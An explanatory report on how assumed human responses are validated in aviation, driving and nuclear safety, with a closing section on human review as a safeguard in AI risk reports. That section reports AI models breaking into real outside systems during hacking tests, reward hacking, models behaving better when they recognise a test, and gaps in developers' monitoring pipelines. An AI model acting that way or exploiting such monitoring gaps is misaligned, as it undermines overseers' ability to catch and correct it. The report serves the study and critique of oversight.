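Training can improve how crews respond to emergencies. *Training for Startle* (Jackman, 2017) reports an experiment by Mike Gillen, a Boeing 737 captain, with 40 two-pilot crews from a large American airline. Half the crews faced a landing-gear warning while fuel ran down, and the other half faced a failure at high altitude like the one on Air France 447. Before the test, some crews in each half had a briefing and an hour of practice at steadying the aircraft first and then analyzing the problem. Gillen scored crews from 1 to 5, where 3 met the FAA's standard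 for airline pilots. The untrained crews averaged about 2.6 and the trained crews about 3.7. Gillen did not test whether the benefit lasts, and the trained crews had practiced the kind of response that the test required.

All 40 crews eventually recovered, including the untrained ones, which seems to conflict with the 747 pilots' critical errors. The researchers probably defined success differently, since a crew can score below standard and still recover. The type of fault also matters. Gawron and Jones (2002) found that all 40 of their pilots recovered from an upset caused by wind shear, a drill pilots know well, but that recovery from stalls caused by ice was inadequate.

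### How quickly drivers take over

In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, written for the FAA, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) reviewed research on pilots' responses to surprise and found that they could not pool the results in a formal meta-analysis. Research on drivers is far more extensive. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*. Takeover time ran from the car's request or the appearance of a hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

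Some studies compared two conditions directly, which shows what makes drivers faster or slower:

| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| Driver has more time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Driver is using a handheld device | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Car's request includes a sound, instead of only a visual signal | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Driver takes over for the second time, instead of the first | 1.00 second faster |
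| Car asks the driver to take over, instead of giving no request | 0.58 seconds faster |
| Driver can anticipate the request | 0.54 seconds faster |

Drivers who have more time use it to check mirrors or adjust their seat, so a slow takeover may just mean the driver was not rushing. The 19.79-second average came from an experiment in which the car gave a 60-second countdown. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025) cites the meta-analysis for the finding that drivers with more time generally take over more slowly but perform better. Some studies in the meta-analysis found that drivers under time pressure responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

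Applying the 2.72-second average to Tesla's Autopilot would be a serious mistake. In 486 of the 520 conditions that Zhang and colleagues analyzed, the driver received a request to take over, but Autopilot issues no such request for a hazard that its software fails to detect.

### Drivers who hit what they were looking at

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, most of them at Volvo Cars, tested that situation on a track. Participants supervised a car that appeared to drive itself almost perfectly, though a driver in the back seat controlled it. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary object, either an inflatable car or a garbage bag. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28 percent) hit the object while looking at it.

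Instructors had told the drivers that the system could miss objects in the lane and that they had to intervene, and the car reminded them whenever they looked away for too long. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reanalyzed the videos in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. The object first came into view about 11 seconds ahead, disappeared behind the other vehicle, and reappeared with about three seconds left at 70 km/h. A third of the drivers who crashed never put their hands on the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked.

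These drivers noticed the object but did not realize that they had to act. About 95 percent of those who crashed said afterward that they had expected the car to handle it. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the automation, and none were among the 30 who reported less. But the drivers rated their trust after the test, so crashing may have influenced their answers.

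Of the 46 drivers who faced the garbage bag, 13 (28 percent) hit it, almost the same share as the 8 of 30 who hit the inflatable car. This suggests that the crashes with the bag weren't simply a matter of drivers not bothering to avoid something harmless. The inflatable car was harmless too, however, so the artificial setting may explain some of the crashes. Even so, nearly all the drivers had their eyes on the road for the last two seconds, and a monitoring camera like the one in Ford's BlueCruise would have judged them attentive.

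Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no clear difference. Nine of the 30 drivers required to do so crashed, as did 12 of the 46 who were not. However, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which drivers with their hands on the wheel reacted faster when the automation failed without alerting them. The type of failure may explain the conflict. Holding the wheel may help when the car steers the wrong way, because the driver can resist the movement by reflex. It is less useful when the car is driving straight toward an obstacle and the driver expects it to stop.

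Lee and colleagues' own experiment also measured seeing and acting separately. In a simulator at the University of Leeds, 48 people drove through a town, sometimes by hand and sometimes while supervising hands-off automation that they knew could not detect hazards. Drivers generally saw the dangers just as early when supervising. But when a pedestrian stepped into the road or an oncoming car turned across it, they braked or steered about 0.6 to 1 second later than when driving by hand. At the 30 mph speed limit, a car travels 8 to 13 meters in that time. The delay appeared even though the drivers had little chance to become complacent, since each drive lasted only about nine minutes and included a potential hazard about once a minute.

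### What declines during a long watch

In Mackworth's clock experiment, people kept watch for up to two hours. The share of signals they detected fell by roughly ten percentage points in the first half hour and more slowly after that. They still detected most signals after half an hour, which Bainbridge gave as the limit of effective watching.

Later researchers disagree about whether watchers become worse at telling signals from background or just more cautious about reporting them. Either change can lower the detection rate, but the false alarm rate can help distinguish them. In the standard mathematical model of detection, a watcher who reports 64 percent of signals and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of harmless events can drop to 37 percent of signals just by becoming more cautious, in which case false alarms fall to 1 percent. If the watcher has instead become worse at telling the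 two apart, detection can fall to the same 37 percent while false alarms stay at 5 percent.

In an experiment by Greenlee and colleagues, as described by Lee and colleagues, people pressed a button whenever they saw a hazard during a 40-minute simulated drive. People supervising automation did about as well overall as people driving by hand, but their performance declined more steeply. Over time they raised more false alarms and became worse at telling hazards from harmless events. If they had only become more reluctant to press the button, false alarms should have fallen. Lee and colleagues object that pressing a button is not the same as braking or steering, so the experiment does not establish how many crashes the decline would cause.

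The vigilance decrement also cannot fully explain the crashes on Volvo's test track, because the drivers who crashed were looking at the object. About 70 percent of them had paid relatively little attention to the road ahead in the previous half hour, which suggests automation complacency as well as a mistaken belief about what the car would do.

### Why forewarned volunteers give a best case

Cardosi and colleagues say that a simulator result for pilots "must be considered 'best case'", because so many things can affect performance in real flights. Volunteers usually arrive rested, practice on the equipment and know that the researchers will give them a problem to handle. The A320 pilots had half an hour to get used to the simulator, and the researchers had told them how to deal with unexpected events. An airline crew on a routine flight may have flown for years without seeing the failure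 being tested.

Drivers in the meta-analysis were a second faster at their second takeover than at their first, and 92 of the 129 studies tested the same people under more than one condition. Repetition gives researchers more data from each volunteer, but only the first trial can come as a complete surprise. The Volvo experiment gave each driver a single hazard after half an hour of uneventful driving. This is closer to a real failure but requires many more volunteers for the same amount of data.

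*Prepared for the expected but unready for the unexpected* (Massironi, Petilli and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in a virtual driving task braked more slowly when their expectations about a distraction were not met, though they kept to their lane more precisely. The 747 pilots were likewise prepared only for what they expected.

Simulators can also make people look worse than they are. Zhang and colleagues point out that drivers may feel less at risk in a simulator and therefore have less reason to hurry. This could make measured response times too long, especially when the hazard is not obviously urgent. The effect is probably smaller for pilots, who treat simulator sessions as professional tests. Valerie Gawron, who ran the upset trials with Jones, told MITRE that measuring pilots in a simulator is "quite different from the real world", where they have to respond correctly at a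 moment's notice.

If simulator tests show crews at their best, a bad result is stronger evidence than a good one. Rested, forewarned captains took more than 40 seconds on average to notice blocked airspeed sensors, so an assumption that airline captains will notice within ten seconds looks untenable. If they had averaged eight seconds, the assumption could still be wrong for crews who were tired or busy.

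### The slow tail

A safety argument depends mainly on the slowest responses, because those are the ones that end in accidents. Response times are lopsided. Nobody can react in less than a fraction of a second, but a few people take many times longer than average. Suppose, for illustration, that drivers' takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for such data, with a median of 2.5 seconds and a typical spread (a standard deviation of 0.5 in the logarithm of the time). The average is then 2.8 seconds, but covering nearly everyone takes much longer:

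| Share of drivers who may respond too late | Time the car must allow |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2.5 seconds |
| 1 in 10 | 4.7 seconds |
| 1 in 100 | 8.0 seconds |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11.7 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16.1 seconds |

If a designer allowed only the average time, more than four drivers in ten would need longer. The figures at the bottom of the table also depend heavily on the assumed shape of the distribution, which can't be checked with experiments on a few dozen people. Even though all 40 of Gillen's crews recovered, that result is statistically compatible with a true failure rate of about 7 percent.

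Zhang and colleagues found that conditions with longer average times also had a wider spread, so an average carries some information about slow responders. But they warn that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and that their data cannot establish how much time would be safe. Some studies also dropped participants who never reacted, which made the published averages too low. Lee and colleagues also excluded trials with technical problems or no captured reaction, although they kept at least 184 of the 192 trials for each kind of hazard.

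People who never respond must be counted separately from slow responders, because allowing more time doesn't help them. If one driver in 1,000 is asleep, allowing 16.1 seconds in the example above still leaves about 11 failures in 10,000, and allowing a full minute still leaves about 10.

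## How regulators now ask for assumed responses to be validated

Measured response times affect a safety approval only if someone has to compare them with the assumed times, a step regulators call validation. For example, a manufacturer that assumes pilots will counter a fault within four seconds can validate this by giving suitable pilots that fault under realistic conditions and timing them.

After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA set up a panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), from the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, an industry body, summarizes the panel's findings on reaction times. FAA guidance told test pilots to allow about one second to recognize a fault and one to three seconds to react. Manufacturers apparently turned this into a design assumption that airline pilots would respond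 correctly within four seconds. The panel found no studies to support the FAA's times, and manufacturers had to justify a recognition time only if they assumed less than one second.

### The NTSB's seven recommendations

In September 2019 the NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations (NTSB, 2019). It wanted Boeing to redo the 737 MAX assessments that assumed immediate and correct pilot action, this time considering "all possible flight deck alerts and indications". Boeing would then have to change the design, procedures or training wherever pilots might not act as assumed. The NTSB also asked for the same review of every other US-certified airliner type and asked the FAA to alert foreign regulators.

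Two more recommendations called for the FAA to develop "robust tools and methods" for validating the assumptions about pilots used in certification, then write these into its rules and re-examine the assumptions its guidance already allowed. The last two called for cockpit systems that help pilots see which failure matters most when several alerts sound at once.

Boeing's redesign of MCAS and the new pilot training dealt with much of the NTSB's concern about that system. Progress on general methods has been slower. In 2023 GAMA wrote that there was still no guidance on how to validate the crew assumptions in a hazard assessment, although it noted a new European memorandum on the subject. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a major revision of its rules, lists four NTSB recommendations that it addresses. None of the seven recommendations is among them, since the most recent of the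 four dates from 2014.

Another committee, which reviewed the FAA's certification process, recommended testing several failures together with the skills that crews can be expected to have. It also wanted manufacturers to tell airlines what they had assumed and to check those assumptions against airlines' experience. The FAA (2022) replied that it would evaluate its existing rules, policy and industry standards. Sharing the assumptions could be especially useful, because an airline that knows them can recognize a flight on which they did not hold. Lion Air had such a flight the evening before the first crash.

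### What Congress ordered in 2020

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 turned some of these ideas into law. Section 115, which GAMA reprints, requires the FAA to write rules for manufacturers that modify an existing aircraft type. The rules must require these manufacturers to assess how each significant change affects the whole aircraft, using realistic pilot response times, and to update the assessment when the design changes again. Manufacturers must also give the FAA the underlying data and assumptions. Such a rule could have forced a new assessment in 2016, when Boeing expanded MCAS, but only if the FAA had judged the change significant.

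Section 119 ordered an expert review of the pilot-response assumptions used in certifying airliners. The experts had to look at failures that set off "multiple, and possibly conflicting, warnings and alerts", compare the assumptions with operational data and research, and consider how pilot training varies around the world. The FAA then had to report the results to Congress.

The same section bars the FAA from certifying a new airliner unless the manufacturer has used realistic response times. These times must be based on tests, analysis or another technical method, and reflect the scientific consensus. But the ban takes effect only after the FAA issues regulations based on the expert review, and the Act lets the FAA decide which regulations are necessary. The FAA's 2024 guidance on safety assessments lists section 115 and the work of earlier advisory groups as its origins, but not the expert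 review.

### What the FAA's 2024 guidance requires

The 2024 rule took effect on 26 September that year. It mainly addresses latent failures, which nobody notices until a second failure makes them dangerous. The details on human responses are in the FAA's circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024), AC 25.1309-1B. Manufacturers may follow the circular or propose another way to meet the rule.

The circular's checks on crew action leave a lot to judgment. The standard is "a reasonable expectation" that the crew will succeed in time, a phrase the FAA does not define. Its instructions on crew action set no number of pilots or pass rate. If the crew may not respond in time, the manufacturer must determine which tasks or systems to change. Specialists review the assumed response, and in complex situations their conclusions "may need to be confirmed" by a simulator or flight test. In simpler cases,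 expert opinion can be enough.

Other parts of the circular are more demanding. Manufacturers should consider how the number of failures affects the crew, as well as conditions that come with a failure and make the crew's job harder, such as smoke or lost communications. The FAA lists a failed sensor that feeds several systems as a possible common cause of multiple failures, and the faulty vane on the MAX was such a sensor. The flight manual should contain every crew action that the manufacturer used to lower a hazard rating.

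The circular also covers assumptions that a manufacturer cannot validate. If the approval depends on such an assumption, the manufacturer should add a safety margin to the analysis or the design, or show that the conclusion holds even if the assumption is somewhat wrong. The rating for MCAS would probably not have met that last condition, because the result was "catastrophic" when one Boeing test pilot responded slowly.

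### EASA's memorandum on diagnosis

In 2022 EASA published a certification memorandum on human factors in hazard assessments for large aircraft. According to ifairworthy's *Human Factors Consideration in Aircraft and System Functional Hazard Assessments*, the memorandum gives manufacturers a structured method for validating their assumptions about crews. The method covers how crews recognize and diagnose a failure, which existing guidance had left out.

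The FAA's checks have no separate step for diagnosis, and elsewhere in its circular the agency asks manufacturers only to consider their assumptions about the crew's ability to diagnose a failure. Much also depends on judgment in Europe, where EASA acknowledges in its guidance on crew error, *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, that showing compliance with requirements on human abilities is often "subject to a great deal of interpretation".

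### Methods from the manufacturers

The NTSB had asked the FAA to develop validation methods, but GAMA took on part of the work. Its human factors specialists reviewed twelve documents on the MAX and made 15 recommendations. They moved tasks from regulators to industry where they thought industry was better placed to do them.

One recommendation is a method for recording and tracing assumptions about crews, along with the training, workload and procedures each assumption depends on. For MCAS, an entry could have linked the assumption that pilots retrim immediately to the "major" hazard rating and to the simulator tests supporting that rating. When Boeing expanded MCAS, its engineers could then have seen which tests to repeat.

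GAMA also wants manufacturers to test crew responses both "in isolation and in combination with other flight deck systems", including systems that a design change does not alter. However, it would let the amount of testing depend partly on how confident the manufacturer is in the assumed response. Boeing was confident about MCAS, so its tests might have been just as narrow under this approach.

GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) sets out a way to predict crew errors during design. Analysts identify possible errors, assess how severe the consequences would be, and validate the results. This could reveal dangerous mistakes before any pilot makes them, but only if the analysts correctly anticipate the conditions in the cockpit. A team that did not know about the stick shaker and the false speed readings would have had little reason to predict that a crew would work on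 the airspeed checklist while MCAS kept pushing the nose down.

GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025) discusses which pilots should take part in these tests. Development test pilots have usually graduated from a test pilot school and know how to evaluate an aircraft's handling. Airline pilots know the routes, company procedures and working conditions, and GAMA says they are generally the closest match to the people who will fly the aircraft. The advice is not mandatory, and GAMA admits that finding a representative group is costly and difficult.

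The 2020 Act goes further for operational evaluations, the tests that help the FAA decide what training pilots need. These must use airline pilots with varying experience, including pilots from foreign airlines. Cardosi and colleagues, at the Volpe Center, interviewed ten FAA staff involved in this work. The staff welcomed the use of airline pilots, but several thought foreign pilots would make results harder to interpret because the FAA does not control their training.

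That concern is fair for an experiment comparing two cockpit designs, but it doesn't justify leaving out foreign pilots when validating a response assumption. They will fly the aircraft, and both MAX crashes involved airlines from outside the United States. Cardosi and colleagues themselves cite research in which pilots who spoke English as a second language took longer to respond to malfunctions because of the technical vocabulary. A test without such pilots could make the assumed response look safer than it is.

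Operational evaluations also tend to use only two or three crews in addition to FAA pilots. If three crews all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63 percent (at 95 percent confidence).

### What validation can do without a predictive method

If Cardosi and colleagues are right that nobody can yet reliably predict how pilots will behave in service, none of GAMA's methods can show that nearly every crew will respond correctly. The methods can still reveal weaknesses in a design, and a trial can refute an assumption if many pilots don't respond as assumed.

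The Volpe researchers also oppose estimating error rates for pilots, as engineers estimate failure rates for components, because people vary too much with training, fatigue and circumstances. They cite earlier interviews in which no manufacturer found such rates useful for certification. But a hazard rating based on an assumed crew response implies an error rate even if nobody writes it down, as the "major" rating for MCAS did. An assessor who considers that rate impossible to estimate has good reason not to base a hazard rating on it.

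Cardosi and colleagues suggest collecting more evidence from actual flights, with the pilots' identities removed, to help the FAA judge manufacturers' assumptions. Manufacturers rarely publish their data on response times and errors because they consider it proprietary. The FAA has also lost some of what it learned from past evaluations, because staff used expert judgment to decide whether to discount a pilot's poor result and did not document their reasons.

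### Full-crew trials of nuclear control rooms

Nuclear regulators ask for a more complete test. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711) guides its staff in reviewing the design of new or heavily modified control rooms. Near the end of the design process, the applicant has whole crews operate a realistic simulator of the finished control room, a test the NRC calls integrated system validation.

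The trial has to include the human actions that the plant's risk assessment treats as important, so that it tests the assessment's assumptions about them. The scenarios cover accidents as well as failures of instruments and displays. The participants should resemble the plant's future operators, so the applicant should not use its own designers or select unusually good crews. The applicant sets pass-or-fail criteria in advance and has to resolve any failure before the NRC accepts the design.

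This approach tests the crew, procedures, alarms and displays together. A scenario like the one at Halden, in which half the crews failed when radiation readings were missing, would quickly reveal a serious weakness. But the approach has the same limits as other simulator studies that use a few forewarned crews, and the NRC tells reviewers to allow for performance varying more in a real plant than in the trial.

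### Continuous checks on drivers

UN Regulation 171, which took effect in 2024, covers driver-assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. The European Union, Britain and Japan are among those that apply UN vehicle regulations, but the United States does not. The regulation requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged and to warn a driver who looks away from the road for about five seconds. If the driver does not respond, the warnings become stronger and eventually the car must stop itself. Manufacturers must also monitor how the systems perform in use and report safety problems to the authorities.

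The car therefore checks on every trip whether the driver is watching, which a trial before approval cannot do. This is a large improvement on Autopilot's early check of steering-wheel torque. But a driver who is watching the road may still fail to act, as many did on Volvo's test track.

### Would these requirements have exposed the missing alerts?

Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS did not include the vane failure or the alerts it causes. A requirement would have exposed this omission only if it had made Boeing start from the failed vane and trace everything the crew would see, hear and feel.

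| Requirement | Would it have exposed the missing alerts? |
|---|---|
| NTSB: consider all possible alerts | Yes, if the FAA had made it mandatory |
| 2020 Act: reassess significant design changes | Probably, because the assessment covers a failure's effects on the whole aircraft |
| FAA's 2024 circular | Possibly, but specialists could still have approved a test of the stabilizer movement alone |
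| EASA's memorandum | Probably, since it is hard to assess a diagnosis without knowing what the crew sees |
| GAMA: test in combination with other cockpit systems | Yes, if Boeing had chosen to do it |
| Airline pilots instead of test pilots | No, because they would have had the same incomplete simulation |
| Integrated trial as in NUREG-0711 | Yes, if one scenario had been a failed vane |
| Driver monitoring as in UN Regulation 171 | No, because attentive pilots can still misread a failure |

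Even with a realistic test, Boeing and the FAA would have had to decide how many failed crews were too many. If one crew in ten had not recovered from a simulated vane failure, Boeing could have blamed those pilots or their training and kept the "major" rating. The NRC's approach makes this harder because the applicant has to set the pass mark before testing begins.

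## Human review as a claimed safeguard in AI risk assessments

No regulator in the United States or the European Union certifies general-purpose AI models before release the way the FAA certified the 737 MAX. Developers assess the risks themselves, and some publish their assessments. They often count on people to catch what a model does wrong, so their assessments contain response assumptions, though developers don't use that term.

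### Four jobs called human review

"Human review" can mean approving an action before an AI system takes it, checking what the system has produced, watching it run, or investigating alerts afterwards. Each job makes different demands on the person:

| Job | What the person must see | What the person must know | What the person must be able to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving an action beforehand | the exact action and everything it will affect | what the action does and whether the task needs it | the action, before it starts |
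| Checking an output | the whole output, such as every changed line of code | what a correct output looks like | its release or use |
| Watching a running system | what the system is doing now and is about to do | what normal operation looks like | the system, in time and without causing new harm |
| Investigating alerts afterwards | the alert and a complete record of events | how to tell a real problem from a false alarm | further access, and any damage still under way |

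Before deleting a folder, a coding agent may show its user a permission prompt asking for approval. The user has to judge from the prompt whether the deletion is safe. If the prompt contains only the agent's summary of the command, the user can't check from it what the command will actually do. The valve light at Three Mile Island had the same weakness, because it showed only that the valve had been signaled to close, not whether it had closed.

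Software companies usually check outputs through pull requests, proposed changes to shared code that a colleague reads before they take effect. The colleague has no fixed time limit, but the volume of code can create the same time pressure. If an agent writes code ten times as fast as a person did, its reviewer has a tenth of the time for each line unless the company adds reviewers.

Uber's safety driver had to watch a running system, the kind of review that leaves the least time to respond and is most exposed to the vigilance decrement. People who investigate alerts have more time, but the harm may already have happened. They can cancel a stolen password before anyone uses it but cannot recall a leaked file. An assessor should therefore give alert investigation much less credit as a safeguard against irreversible harm.

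Gaube and colleagues point out that overseers can intervene only if they understand that action is needed and have the control to take it. They distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which developers study a system's behavior over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign it. If a risk assessment mentions only "human review," readers cannot tell which kind to expect.

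### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published a series of assessments of the risk that a model is misaligned, or acts against its developer's intentions. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) rated the risk of serious harm from misalignment as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its rating to "low". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

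Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) splits the risk into the likelihood that the model attempts something harmful and the likelihood that the attempt succeeds despite monitoring and security. Human review affects the second likelihood. This split resembles the formula that multiplies a machine's failure rate by the probability that the operator fails to stop the harm.

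Anthropic illustrates its reasoning with two extremes. It would consider serious harm very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and "humans are heavily involved in reviewing and iterating on their work". It would consider harm more likely if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with "very little human oversight". Mythos Preview fell between the two, since employees used it extensively as an autonomous agent, sometimes with frequent human interaction and sometimes without. The first extreme combines weak models with heavy review, so readers cannot tell from it how much risk Anthropic thinks the review removes.

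Anthropic's February 2026 report lists "informal monitoring in the course of ordinary internal usage" among the safeguards, along with automated scans of past sessions and monitoring of pull requests. Employees who work with a model every day may well notice odd behavior that the scans aren't designed to detect. But they also have their own work to finish, and automation complacency appears when people monitor a system while doing other tasks. Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight has to be deliberate, with the organization assigning and training named people to do it.

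According to the April update, Anthropic checks its training tasks before training for loopholes that would reward a model for cheating. The company found and fixed numerous problems this way but missed some, and it writes that it has "not quantified the effectiveness" of the process. As with the Tesla crash counts, the catch rate can't be calculated from the number of problems found without knowing the total number of problems.

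In a related check, Anthropic looked for training tasks that might encourage a model to seek power. Software scored the tasks, and people then reviewed the highest-scoring ones and found nothing concerning. This was a sensible use of scarce reviewers, but the reviewers could not catch a dangerous task that the software had scored low.

Three days after publication, Anthropic clarified that the testers who tried to defeat its training monitoring had attacked one key component, not the full system. Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS had a similar gap. A component can pass its test even when the full system fails to get the right information to the right person.

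Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. For both, it claims that catastrophic harm from the company's own use of its models is "likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment is already known or appears only in certain contexts. If the misalignment is unknown and affects a model's behavior everywhere, it claims only that mitigation is "somewhat likely". These terms cover a wide range of success rates. A safeguard that stops 70 percent of attempts and one that stops 95 percent are both likely to work, but the first lets through six times as many attempts.

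The people at the end of this process appear to have a modest workload. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says about 50 cases a week are sent for manual review. At half an hour each, that would be 25 hours of work, so these reviewers need not be overwhelmed, though the figure leaves out any cases that never reach them.

### Cases that never reach a reviewer

A reviewer can catch a problem after the fact only if the company recorded the session, the software flags it, and the reviewer recognizes the problem. Suppose the company records 90 percent of sessions, the software flags 80 percent of the harmful ones among them, and reviewers recognize 90 percent of those. The whole process then catches about 65 percent of harmful sessions, even though reviewers catch 90 percent of the ones they see.

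Anthropic has had failures at the first two stages. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a setting meant only for internal use turned off, for some of the company's contractors, the filters that block dangerous biological content. The setting also turned off logging, so the flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". Human review of alerts should have received no credit for those conversations. Anthropic later had a Claude model read the surviving raw transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams. This case concerned misuse by people, not misalignment, but any review that starts from alerts can fail the same way.

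One of the cybersecurity incidents went undetected for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan overlooked a set of transcripts, and the company did not discover the fourth incident, which happened in January, until August, when it was gathering material for an outside evaluator.

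Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. One person spending a minute on each would have needed about 85 working years. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but four cases are a small test. Even if they were typical of all such incidents, finding all four is statistically compatible with a search that catches as few as 47 percent of them.

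AI systems therefore now do much of what these documents call monitoring, and people see a small selection of the material. This may be the only practical arrangement at such volumes, but it makes a reviewer's success depend on software that may share blind spots with the model under review, especially when both come from the same company.

### Google DeepMind's premise about ordinary oversight

Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming for Gemini 2.5 Pro rests partly on the premise that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". The company reasons that normal supervision has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their employers. An AI model under similar supervision would therefore need the stealth of a top human, and tests indicated that Gemini lacked it.

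The assumption about oversight determines how capable a model must be before it counts as dangerous. If ordinary review catches less than Google DeepMind assumes, a much less stealthy model could do severe harm, and the tests would have used the wrong threshold. Boeing's assumption about pilots similarly affected the hazard rating for MCAS.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found no formal threat modelling, case studies or empirical evidence for this premise and called it an intuitive analogy. The reviewers offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In both cases, a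 single bad change that nobody had tried to hide got through the company's ordinary controls.

A few clear exceptions are enough to refute the premise that severe harm cannot get past ordinary review. Two accidents are too few to show how often review fails, and companies make huge numbers of software changes without disaster, so ordinary review could still usually prevent severe harm. A safety case based on that weaker claim would need to estimate how often it does.

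The reviewers also applied the carmakers' scales of severity, exposure and controllability. Severity was high by definition, and exposure could be high if Google used the model across its products. They judged controllability uncertain, because a model might get around its overseers. Given those ratings, the argument would need much stronger engineering evidence than Google DeepMind had published.

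### METR's reviews of the reports

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and developers' safety claims, has reviewed several of Anthropic's assessments. In March 2026, it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible (METR 2026). It considered several supporting claims weak without more analysis, and noted some mild misbehavior that Anthropic's tests had missed. It worried most that a model may recognize a test and behave better than it otherwise would.

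METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is some evidence of safety, but it does little to rule out rare failures. A failure that happens once a year on average has about a 91 percent chance of not occurring in a given five-week period.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's best guess was again that Anthropic's risk rating, now "low", was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

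METR saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report, and they led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have overestimated this safeguard. Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold details of their monitoring, since describing its gaps could help someone exploit them. But the public then depends on outside reviewers who can see the unredacted text.

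METR based this fairly brief review solely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. METR's agreement rests mostly on what the models cannot yet do, so it will weaken as they improve. In April, Anthropic had disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It thought the errors posed no significant risk with Mythos Preview, but wrote that the same standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable models.

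### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The Act's high-risk category includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education, public administration and medicine. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the Act's other safeguards.

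The developer can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organization that will use it, or both. The measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, and stay aware of their tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard or override an output and stop the system safely.

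These abilities cover most of what a person needs to respond successfully, including the diagnosis that the FAA's checks leave out. But Article 14 sets no required catch rate or response time. Its most concrete rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

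These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as machinery. Even then, Article 14 will not ordinarily apply to a developer's use of coding agents on its own software, which is the main setting in Anthropic's reports.

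### Why compliance is hard to test

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) considers how to check that an organization meets Article 14 of the EU AI Act. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that the organization has told overseers about the risk of trusting the system too much, trained them in its limits, and given them a stop button. Such an audit costs little, but an organization can pass it even if its oversight prevents no harm.

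The crashes and experiments with automated cars support this. The drivers on Volvo's test track had clear instructions and working brakes, which nearly meets all three items, yet more than a quarter of them hit the obstacle.

Researchers could instead have overseers monitor the system for a set period and record whether the overseers detect bad outputs, step in when necessary and override the right decisions. Langer and colleagues regard this as much better evidence but warn that it takes time, money and people trained in experimental psychology. Results from one hospital or hiring office may not apply to another. It is also unclear how soon a company should repeat the test after it updates the system or replaces its staff.

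Some oversight duties have no agreed right answer to test against. To score how well an overseer catches unfair decisions, the tester needs to know which decisions were unfair, and common definitions of fairness conflict. It is also hard to measure whether someone is "aware" of overtrust. According to the paper, without concrete standards "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant", and a company could defend whatever it had done as the best option available. A cautious small business might instead avoid a useful system because it cannot tell what the law requires.

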